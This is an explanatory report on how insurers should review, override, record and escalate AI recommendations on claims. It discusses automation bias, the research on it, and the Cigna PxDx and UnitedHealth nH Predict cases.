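Reviewers often have a third choice, which is to find out more before deciding. In the water damage example, the insurer could send an assessor for £200. Suppose the assessor supports the customer in 90% of cases where the refusal is wrong and 10% of cases where it is right, and the reviewer follows the assessor. The table shows the average loss per case for each choice, including the assessor's fee.

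| What the reviewer knows | Accept the refusal | Override it | Send an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the 5% error rate | £450 | £2,850 | £530 |
| The customer sounds sincere | £857 | £2,714 | £557 |
| A reason conflicts with a document | £3,103 | £1,966 | £707 |

Without any signal, the assessor's visit costs slightly more than it saves. The sincere voice was too weak a signal to justify an override, but it does justify sending the assessor. Even with the stronger signal, the visit is better than overriding at once. A weak failure signal is therefore usually a reason to ask a question, and many questions cost much less than £200. A call to the plumber might settle the matter in ten minutes.

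More information is worth having only if it could change the decision. Getting it also takes time. If a family cannot use its kitchen until the insurer decides, three more weeks without a kitchen counts against waiting for an assessor, and it may be better to override now.

### How far to trust the figures

The numbers in these examples are invented, and few insurers will have precise ones of their own. An insurer can estimate the error rate by having experienced staff review a random sample of past cases without seeing what the system recommended. Counting successful appeals is a poor substitute. If 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong but only one in ten of those customers appeals, the count will give an error rate of 0.5% instead of 5%.

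To find out how informative a signal is, staff have to compare how often it appears in right and wrong recommendations. Staff who review last month's mistakes might find that the customer sounded sincere in 40% of them. If the customer also sounded sincere in about 40% of the cases with right recommendations, that signal does not help staff identify mistakes.

Small samples are another problem. If staff find 20 wrong recommendations and 8 of them show the signal, the estimated share is 40%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. In the example with the conflicting document, this uncertainty alone would put the chance of error between 20% and 46%, a range that includes the cut-off. For some decisions, staff may never learn whether the recommendation was right, because nobody observes what a declined applicant would have claimed.

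The rule is therefore most useful in clear cases, where a signal is far too weak to justify an override or a decisive document is more than strong enough. When the result is close to the cut-off, it is usually safest to get more information. The insurer should set *A* and *B* for each type of decision. Otherwise, reviewers who value the losses differently could give different answers to two customers with the same claim.

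### Harm to customers and unequal treatment

A reasonable objection to much of this evidence is that profit and default rates measure what matters to the company. The automated car loans were more profitable partly because their interest rates were higher, by 0.44 percentage points according to the slides by Jansen and colleagues. In the Chinese study, officers charged an average of 14.5% when the AI had recommended 18.2%. A borrower might prefer the human decision in both cases.

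The problem is worse in claims. If an insurer wrongly rejects a £3,000 claim and the customer never complains, the insurer saves £3,000. Judged on profit alone, the mistake would count as a success, and a reviewer who corrected it would seem to have cost the insurer money.

The best reply is to keep the comparison but change how the loss is measured. The £9,000 in the example already includes the customer's loss, and an insurer can raise it for a customer who would lose a home or go without treatment. A higher figure lowers the cut-off and justifies more overrides. But a reviewer still needs evidence that the particular recommendation is wrong, because a high value for *A* does not strengthen a weak signal.

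Concern for fairness doesn't justify unrestricted overriding either. Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges were giving up accuracy to treat defendants more equally. Only about a third of the judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, and the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. After a vivid violent case, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants but did not change significantly for white defendants. Discretion can still improve fairness under the right conditions. In the experiment where loan officers questioned AI recommendations, their decisions were both fairer and more accurate, according to ASU News.

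An average loss can look acceptable even if the wrong refusals fall mostly on one group, so someone has to compare error rates between groups as well. Some duties also cannot be traded against money. The insurer must pay a claim the policy covers even when refusing would be cheaper, and an unlawfully discriminatory refusal is unacceptable even if the model is accurate overall. A reviewer who suspects that wrong refusals fall mostly on one group should correct the case at hand and report the pattern, because an override does not help the customers whose files went to someone else.

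## How to make, record and escalate an override

An override by itself corrects one decision. The insurer can find the other customers with the same problem only if the reviewer also records what was wrong and reports it to someone who can fix it.

### The procedure

In this invented example, a pipe bursts in a customer's home on 9 November 2026, causing £3,000 of damage. The system recommends refusing the claim because the home had been unoccupied for more than 60 days, which the policy excludes.

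1. Form a view from the file. Before opening the recommendation, the handler reads the claim form, the plumber's report and the policy, and writes one line: "Sudden burst, customer living there, pay subject to invoice."

2. Compare this view with the output and its reasons. The system has counted 66 days without an occupant. Even if the handler had agreed with the refusal, the reason would be worth checking, because a fault that makes no difference to this claim may harm the next customer.

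3. Name the failure signal. According to the claim form, the customer was away from 4 to 11 September. The system recorded only the first date and counted from there to the day of the leak. A colleague could verify this contradiction in a minute. A handler who can't name a signal should look for more information before considering an override.

4. Decide within one's authority. The handler phones the customer, who emails an electricity bill showing normal use in October. The chance that the recommendation is wrong is now far above any sensible cut-off, and £3,000 is within the handler's limit.

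5. Record the override immediately. An explanation that someone reconstructs after a complaint is less reliable.

6. Inform the people affected. They include the customer and anyone who may already have acted on the recommendation, such as a broker. EIOPA expects insurers to explain an AI system's influence on a significant decision in simple language if the customer asks. The handler should also check that no automated refusal letter has gone out.

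7. Report the fault to the model's owner, the person or unit that coordinates its development, monitoring and documentation. This definition comes from OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, the Canadian financial regulator's guidance on managing models, which will apply to insurers from 1 May 2027.

### Whether to look at the output first

Forming a view before seeing the recommendation takes longer. Suppose a handler needs 8 minutes to check a file with the recommendation on the screen, but 15 minutes to form an independent view and then compare it with the recommendation. A day's 40 files would take 5 hours 20 minutes with the first method and 10 hours with the second.

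This way, the recommendation cannot influence how the handler reads the file. A handler who has just read "unoccupied" may look for signs of an empty house and miss the return date.

However, a first opinion can be hard to give up. In an experiment published in 2022 by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with the help of AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not slow them down, but it might slow down staff reviewing a thirty-page claims file, which takes much longer to read than an X-ray.

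A reasonable compromise is for handlers to form their own view first on recommended refusals and on a random tenth of the other cases. If 6 of the 40 files are refusals, this adds a little over an hour to the day. The random cases matter because a handler who forms an independent view only on refusals will rarely notice claims that the system wrongly pays.

### Who may override what

Insurers commonly limit what each underwriter may accept alone, by sum insured and type of risk, and require a senior colleague to approve anything above the limit. They can set similar limits on overrides. EIOPA expects insurers' policy documents to include escalation procedures but lets insurers choose the levels. The amounts below are invented.

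| Who | May do alone | Needs a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Correct an input and rerun the model; hold a letter or payment; pay up to £5,000 against a recommended refusal | Refuse a claim that the system would pay |
| Claims manager | Pay up to £50,000 against a recommended refusal; send all cases with a suspect reason to staff for two days | Keep that arrangement in place for longer |
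| Head of claims, or the duty manager out of hours | Suspend the system | Restart it, with the agreement of the model's owner and a tester who did not build it |

The direction of an override matters as well as the amount. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference on financial risk, uses "low-side override" for accepting a case the system would reject, and "high-side override" for rejecting one it would accept. The company will eventually see a bad low-side override in its losses, but it may never discover a bad high-side override, because the customer may give up. This is why the table requires a second person for refusals of any size.

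Accepting a recommendation should require as much authority as overriding it. If the system recommends refusing a £20,000 claim, and a handler can refuse it alone but needs a manager's approval to pay it, the handler has a reason to agree with the system. The £5,000 limit should therefore apply whether the handler accepts or overrides the recommendation.

Escalated cases need a deadline. For example, if the manager has not replied within two working days, the case could go to the next person up. The refusal should not take effect while the case is waiting for a decision. If the manager rejects the override, the handler's reason should stay on the record, since it may be the first report of a wider fault.

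Reports about the model itself have to reach someone who can change it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for American banks, describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes. These people are specialists who evaluate whole models. Claims handlers will rarely have this standing, so they need a direct way to reach someone who does.

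### Asking for reasons

Many systems ask for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees. A risk assessment form in Ohio SACWIS, the state's child welfare records system, works this way, although its risk level is calculated without AI. A worker who selects "Yes" to override the result must tick at least one reason and type an explanation before the assessment can go through. Selecting "No" disables those fields and keeps the calculated level, so the worker can agree with one click.

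The little extra work the form requires might discourage the weakest overrides, which would help because overrides often make decisions worse, as the bail judges' did. But the form takes as long for a reviewer with a decisive document as for one with a hunch, and at the end of a long day either might click "No". The insurer also doesn't find out why its staff agree.

Staff may also avoid the form by changing an input until the score falls below the threshold, which leaves no override on record. SAS, which sells analytics software, warns in a blog post that companies create blind spots if they don't accept that overrides and adjustments happen.

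If staff had to write an explanation for every acceptance, 40 acceptances at one minute each would take 40 minutes a day, and staff would probably soon be pasting in the same sentence. It may be better to ask the reviewer in every case, whether they accept or override, which document settles the main reason. At 15 seconds each, this takes ten minutes a day. An override still needs a few more lines, because somebody has to act on it.

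### A completed record

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Home insurance, burst pipe on 9 November 2026, £3,000 |
| Output | Refuse |
| Version | Claims model 4.1; document reader 2.3, in use since 12 October |
| Stated reason | Home unoccupied for 66 days; policy allows 60 |
| Contradicting fact | Claim form, page 2: away "4 to 11 September"; the reader recorded only 4 September |
| Further check | Phoned customer on 16 November; October electricity bill shows normal use |
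| Decision | Override and pay, subject to invoice |
| Authority | Handler, limit £5,000 |
| People informed | Customer, by phone and letter; automated refusal letter cancelled |
| Follow-up | Fault reported to the owner of the document reader on 16 November; reply due on 18 November |

With this record, a colleague can check the decision in a few minutes, and the owner has the version number and the exact error. A record that contains only "reviewed, agree" would look the same whether or not the handler had opened the file. A useful acceptance can still be short: "Agree. Customer's email of 2 November confirms the house has been empty since July."

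Bank supervisors offer little guidance on what an override record should contain. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track the overrides' performance. According to PwC's *The future of insurance model risk management* (2026), it also influenced insurers, most of which were not directly subject to it. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it in April 2026 with guidance that does not mention overrides and excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance recommends user feedback and documentation that helps a bank track exceptions, but supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance.

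The insurance guidance has a similar gap. The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) contains a draft of the questionnaire for examining insurers that ten American states helped pilot. The draft has questions about each high-risk model's version number and degree of automation, and about whether the insurer tracks complaints about AI, but none about overrides. EIOPA's examples of records for higher-risk systems mainly concern how the insurer built, tested and secured the model.

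OSFI goes further than these by listing "excessive overrides" among the reasons to retire a model. It does not define "excessive", and an insurer would have to record its overrides to apply the test.

### After one confirmed error

The handler reports that the document reader drops the end of a date range, a fault that could affect other files. The model's owner can reproduce it with a few test documents and find out when it began. Suppose it began with version 2.3 on 12 October. In the five weeks since then, the system has processed 412 home claims and recommended refusing 38 because the home was unoccupied. Staff read all 38 in about ten hours and find nine wrong refusals, including the original one.

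The search should also cover files without the same stated reason, because some customers may have withdrawn a claim after a handler mentioned the exclusion. Staff could also read 30 random refusals made for other reasons. Finding no errors would be reassuring, but the true error rate could still be around 10%.

Other departments may use the same document reader. In life underwriting, it could read "off work from 4 to 11 September" as an absence that never ended. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls a failure that spreads this way a "cross-layer cascade" and recommends keeping an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation and the decision to its effects. With such a chain, the owner could list every decision that used a date from version 2.3 instead of guessing which departments to ask.

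The insurer should then reopen the wrongly refused claims, pay them and consider compensation for the delay. EIOPA accepts that an insurer's existing complaints procedure will normally be enough for customers harmed by AI, but these customers have no reason to suspect a software fault. The insurer should therefore write to them without waiting for complaints, explaining what went wrong and how to claim for any further damage the refusal caused.

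### Whether to pause the system

The insurer also has to decide what the system may do until someone fixes the fault. It could send staff every refusal the system recommends for an unoccupied home, return to the previous version of the document reader, or suspend the system.

Nine wrong refusals in five weeks is nearly two a week, which costs about £16,000 a week at the £9,000 per wrong refusal assumed in the earlier decision rule. Having staff review the eight or so refusals of this type each week would take two hours, at 15 minutes each. Processing all 82 weekly claims by hand would take about 60 hours, at 45 minutes each. Reviewing only these refusals is clearly better here, provided that the fault affects only this type.

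A full suspension makes more sense if nobody can tell which cases the fault affects, or if the harm would be hard to reverse, as when a patient goes without treatment. It also requires enough trained people to do the work, which American car lenders seem to have lacked during the pandemic. OSFI expects institutions to have contingency plans, including escalation procedures, for a model that deteriorates, fails or becomes unavailable. It also suggests keeping retired models for a time as a possible fallback. However, an older model may be out of date, and staff who have not assessed a claim unaided for years may be slow.

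Stopping an agent does not undo the letters it has sent or the payments it has made. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, therefore lists rollback procedures, logs of the agent's actions and a meaningful ability for people to override it among the requirements for agents. Fintech News Singapore reports that a framework in Singapore for agents in finance covers how they get authorisation to act, what triggers human oversight and what firms record about consequential decisions.

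The framework accompanies guidelines from Singapore's central bank that cover AI in all financial institutions. The guidelines will take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), but Digital Policy Alert lists the controls on an AI system's life cycle as starting a year later. Those controls included human oversight, monitoring and change management in the consultation draft, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

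### Overrides as training data

An override shows only that a reviewer disagreed with the model, so the model's owner should not treat every override as a correction when retraining it. If underwriters override 100 recommendations and 40 of those changes make the decision worse, retraining on all 100 adds 40 mistakes to the training data. Overrides would then become rarer, and the model would appear to have improved because it now made the same errors as the underwriters.

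Acceptances can be just as misleading. If the insurer treats every "reviewed, agree" as confirmation, the eight other wrong refusals will enter the training data as correct.

Even a correct override can teach a model the wrong lesson when it depends on soft information. If a handler clears a customer with repeated water claims because the leaks came from the flat upstairs, a model with no field for the source of a leak may instead learn that repeated water claims are harmless, or that people who live in flats are more honest.

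The owner should therefore find out why each override happened before using it. In the burst pipe claim, the document reader needs repair, and the claims model may not need retraining. If the model lacked a relevant fact, adding a field may solve the problem. If the model had the right facts but still seems to have been wrong, experienced staff can judge the case again without seeing the recommendation or the override. The owner can then use their answer, or the actual outcome if it is known.

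The owner should also tell the reviewer what the investigation found. A handler who learns that their report led to eight more corrected claims has good reason to report the next fault, and one whose override was wrong can learn from the mistake.

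## How human review becomes a formality

Staff can have a checklist, the authority to override and a form for recording overrides, and still approve almost everything the system recommends. This can happen unintentionally, because several ordinary pressures each make agreeing a little easier. In two well-known American health insurance cases, however, customers allege that the company itself reduced human review to signing off.

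### The output comes first

A reviewer who sees a number before forming a view tends to start from that number and adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A system's output is harder to set aside than a random number because the output is usually relevant.

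*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of anchoring and automation bias in pathology, compares each person's estimate before and after seeing the AI's prediction. Suppose a claims manager would have valued an injury at £4,000, sees a recommendation of £2,500 and settles on £3,000. The manager has moved £1,000 towards the system and stopped £500 short of it, so the study's formula gives a reliance of

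1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 500) ≈ 67%.

High reliance can be appropriate, since the system may be right. The study therefore counts automation bias only when someone answers correctly alone, then incorrectly with help from an AI that is wrong. An insurer whose staff always see the recommendation first cannot measure reliance or automation bias this way, because it never learns what they would have decided alone.

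### Agreeing takes less work

Many systems, like Ohio's risk assessment form, make disagreeing more work than agreeing. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to enter the right value.

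The second group made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not fall (68%, against 66% in the first group). Extra work seems to discourage bad corrections as well as good ones. In insurance, these two effects would not cancel out if a wrong refusal did three times as much harm as a wrong payment.

Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be caught only by understanding the rules. Each type appeared in only a few tables, so these figures are rough. A trained claims handler should know the rules better, but might still notice a transposed digit more easily than a misapplied exclusion.

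People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because people were already trying.

Insurance staff probably have the same tendency to avoid extra work, but the exact rates do not apply to them. More than half of the figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which would be an extraordinary error rate for a working claims system. The participants also had no customers to answer to.

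### Targets leave no time

Suppose an insurer buys a system that should cut the time per claim from 45 minutes to 15, and sets a target of 30 claims per 7.5-hour day. A handler who agrees with every recommendation meets the target exactly, but one who finds a contradiction and works through the claim by hand needs 45 minutes for it and falls two claims behind.

Nobody has told the handler to agree. Fifteen minutes may be enough for most claims, but it's too little for the few where review matters. If the employer measures only the number of completed claims, the person who reads least will look the most productive. Pressure late in the day can also weaken review, as with the loan officers whose contribution fell when they were mentally tired.

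### Wrong overrides attract more blame

If a reviewer overrides a correct refusal, the record shows who did it and why, but if they accept a wrong one, the mistake is easy to blame on the system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Accepting a recommendation can feel like inaction, although it is also a decision.

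The effect on a careful reviewer could be large. In the earlier water damage example, a wrong refusal cost £9,000 and a wrong payment cost £3,000, so the cut-off for overriding was 25%. Suppose the reviewer expects to be blamed for nine in ten wrong overrides but only one in ten wrong acceptances. Weighted by blame, the losses become £2,700 for a wrong override and £900 for a wrong acceptance, which raises the reviewer's personal cut-off to 2,700 ÷ 3,600, or 75%.

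This reviewer would let a refusal stand despite being 60% sure it was wrong. Better training in spotting errors would not help much, because the reviewer already suspects the error.

### A long run of correct outputs

A reviewer who checks 40 files a day from a system that is wrong in 1% of cases will encounter an error about every two and a half days. Most checks find nothing, so checking starts to seem pointless. If the reviewer then misses these few errors, the system's record will look perfect, and checking will seem even less necessary.

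Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they made the first three AI outputs all correct or all wrong, but three outputs are very few compared with months of work.

A more accurate system can leave fewer errors uncorrected even if reviewers pay less attention. For example, if an old system gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong and reviewers catch 60 of those errors, 40 remain. If its replacement gets 10 wrong and the less attentive reviewers catch only 2, 8 remain. Customers are much better off, but the insurer can no longer claim that human review is their main protection.

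### Skills fade without practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation: it leaves people with the difficult cases but takes away the easy ones that would have given them practice. A claims handler who never assesses an ordinary burst pipe is less able to recognise an unusual one, and new staff may never learn to.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the introduction, but in only 22.4% afterwards.

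The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. Finding a growth on a moving image is also quite different from reading a policy. But the result makes it risky to assume that experienced staff will keep their skills after an automated system arrives.

### How strong automation bias is among professionals

Many experiments on automation bias use people who have little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine had recruited online crowdworkers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker or absent among experts doing their own kind of task.

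This is encouraging for insurers, whose reviewers are mostly experienced people doing their own jobs. But most of the studies that found the bias involved predicting a future outcome, which is difficult and is also what underwriters do. Experts in an experiment also may not face the targets and fear of blame they would face at work.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to judge by the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

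In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could have made this mistake. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

Both groups also "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers interpret as algorithm aversion. But judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change. It therefore probably overstates the aversion.

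Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study cannot establish this. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also already better at recognising aircraft in the practice rounds, although adjusting for that did not remove the gap.

The participants in this experiment always answered before seeing the advice, which is the most important difference from an insurance desk. Staff who see the recommendation first may follow wrong advice more often. The experiment also could not measure how often people miss problems that a system did not flag.

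### Colossus

Insurers faced complaints about this kind of influence long before current AI. Colossus, a program that many American insurers adopted in the 1990s, estimates what an injury claim is worth. An adjuster enters the injuries, treatment and prognosis, and the program converts them into points and then into a recommended settlement range. The insurer sets the dollar value of the points by "tuning" the program, usually with its own past settlements.

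In 2012 the Consumer Federation of America published a report by Mark Romano, a former insurance claims manager, who alleged that insurers could lower payments by tuning the program with unrepresentative settlements. Suppose nine past claims settled for $10,000 and one for $30,000. Leaving out the largest would reduce the average from $12,000 to $10,000. An adjuster would see only a plausible range for one injured person, so could not notice the change.

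Insurers defended Colossus as a way to treat similar injuries consistently, and said adjusters still made the final decision. Regulators from most US states examined Allstate and criticised inconsistent tuning of the software and weak oversight. In 2010 the company agreed to pay $10 million and improve both to settle the examination, but the settlement did not establish that it had systematically underpaid people.

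### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). It compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses that justify it, so it is closer to a fixed rule than to modern AI.

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors signed PxDx refusals in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

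At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours, which is roughly 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, who helped create Cigna's PxDx system, told ProPublica that reviewing every refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Before PxDx, paying a small bill had often been cheaper for Cigna than reviewing it.

Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, and one document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test as medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified and Cigna paid.

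Much of this account comes from former employees, some of them anonymous, who may be more critical than those who stayed, but internal documents supported the main figures. Online reviews in which claims adjusters describe AI at work have a similar weakness, because people with a grievance have more reason to post.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it promised decisions by a medical director but used PxDx to make them. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests and treatments and to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

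Cigna gives a fuller reply in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which both sides set out their positions. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give another. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal, and could reverse it on appeal. Cigna had also told ProPublica that these reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

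The court has not yet decided which account is true. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California found in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. It also dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits, so the case is now mainly about how Cigna made its decisions.

The judge assumed that the other plaintiffs' allegations were true, as is usual at this stage. On that assumption, letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the insurance plan. The judge added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

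In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other patients. Written arguments on this request would continue until March 2027, and the trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns a prediction rather than a rule. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care, for example in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Families of patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgment to end payment too early.

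That month, the news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied only to an employee's average, the employee would have to offset each longer stay with a shorter one. An employee who knew that a patient needed more time could therefore still have a strong reason to follow the prediction.

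The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. Very few people appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than those who did not, so this figure cannot show what share of all refusals were wrong.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It has described the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says medical directors make the decisions under Medicare's rules. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves the question of whether the tool decides coverage for later in the case.

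The order also cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company may have changed other practices at the same time.

An earlier ruling allowed claims for breach of contract and bad faith to continue, because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. The March 2026 order requires the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations. These could show whether it penalised them for disagreeing with the tool. The company does not have to disclose the tool's source code.

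UnitedHealth Group asked to change its defence in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August. The plaintiffs replied in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) made the plaintiffs' expert evidence for representing other patients due on 14 September. None of these documents settles whether UnitedHealth wrongly ended anyone's care.

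Cigna's doctors allegedly lacked the time and the patient's file, and UnitedHealth's staff allegedly had a target that discouraged them from disagreeing with the computer. If these allegations are true, too much trust in a computer was not the main problem at either company, and lessons about automation bias would have changed little.

### When oversight makes a flawed system look safe

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green compared 41 policies on government use of algorithms with research on how people use such systems, and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. Green argued that the requirement nevertheless reassures the public, so agencies can introduce systems they would otherwise struggle to justify. Green also argued that when something goes wrong, the agency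 or the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an employee who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone", because the employee shields the technology from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had also left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

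The insurance equivalent would be a claims handler who signs recommended refusals in bulk. If one turns out to be unlawful, the record names the handler but not the manager who set the target or the team that chose the threshold. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if a military's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not the individual operator.

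One reply to Green is that people sometimes do catch errors, as the child welfare workers in Allegheny County and the evaluators in the lending experiments did. Green's proposal allows for this. Before the public has a say on the plan, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. Insurers don't put their software to a public vote, but a board or a supervisor could ask for the same evidence.

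Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that a person in an automated process may serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as explaining a decision, treating the customer with dignity or slowing the process down. This is fair, since a customer whose kitchen has flooded may value a conversation even if it doesn't change the payment. But an insurer that employs someone to explain decisions should not also count that person as a safeguard against wrong ones.

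Elish's argument has limits too. A reviewer deserves some of the blame if they had the file, enough time and the authority to pay the claim, but ignored a bank record proving that the customer had paid the premium. Blame is much harder to justify if the reviewer had seconds per case or risked a poor appraisal for disagreeing. Before disciplining a reviewer for a missed error, an insurer should therefore establish whether a competent colleague with the same workload and information would have caught it.

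## Training and screen design that help reviewers catch errors

Even when reviewers have the file, enough time and the authority to disagree, an insurer still has to decide what to teach them and what to show on their screens. Most of the evidence on both comes from medicine and lending. It suggests that people with general AI training still follow wrong advice quite often. Changes to the screen can help, but some work by making people follow the system more, which is only useful when the system is right.

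### Trained doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors.

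The doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT. The average difference understates the effect of the errors on the cases that contained them, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were right. If the errors affected only those cases, scores in them fell by about 28 points.

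The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the harm. It cannot show whether the training had any effect, because it had no untrained group. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25.

Wrong information, rather than automation bias, might explain the result. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory report will also make worse diagnoses, and few people would call that automation bias. To separate the two explanations, a trial would have to present the same errors as coming from another source, such as a colleague. The objection seems fair, although the doctors could check the advice against the case notes and their usual reference works.

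For an insurer, the objection affects what to teach staff more than it affects the risk. If staff trust computers too much, a course should aim to reduce that trust, but if they would believe any plausible statement, it should teach them to verify facts. Verification is the safer thing to teach because it helps in both cases.

Teaching staff only to distrust the system could make their decisions worse. In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained doctors completed similar cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so even these doctors seem to have passed up some good advice.

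### Traffic lights for each case

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a change to the screen. In the study, 72 trained doctors received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors added deliberately. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, and scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

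According to the trial plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colour of the light depended on how three language models, one of them ChatGPT's own, rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if all three models were 100% confident. A warning about relying on the system stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

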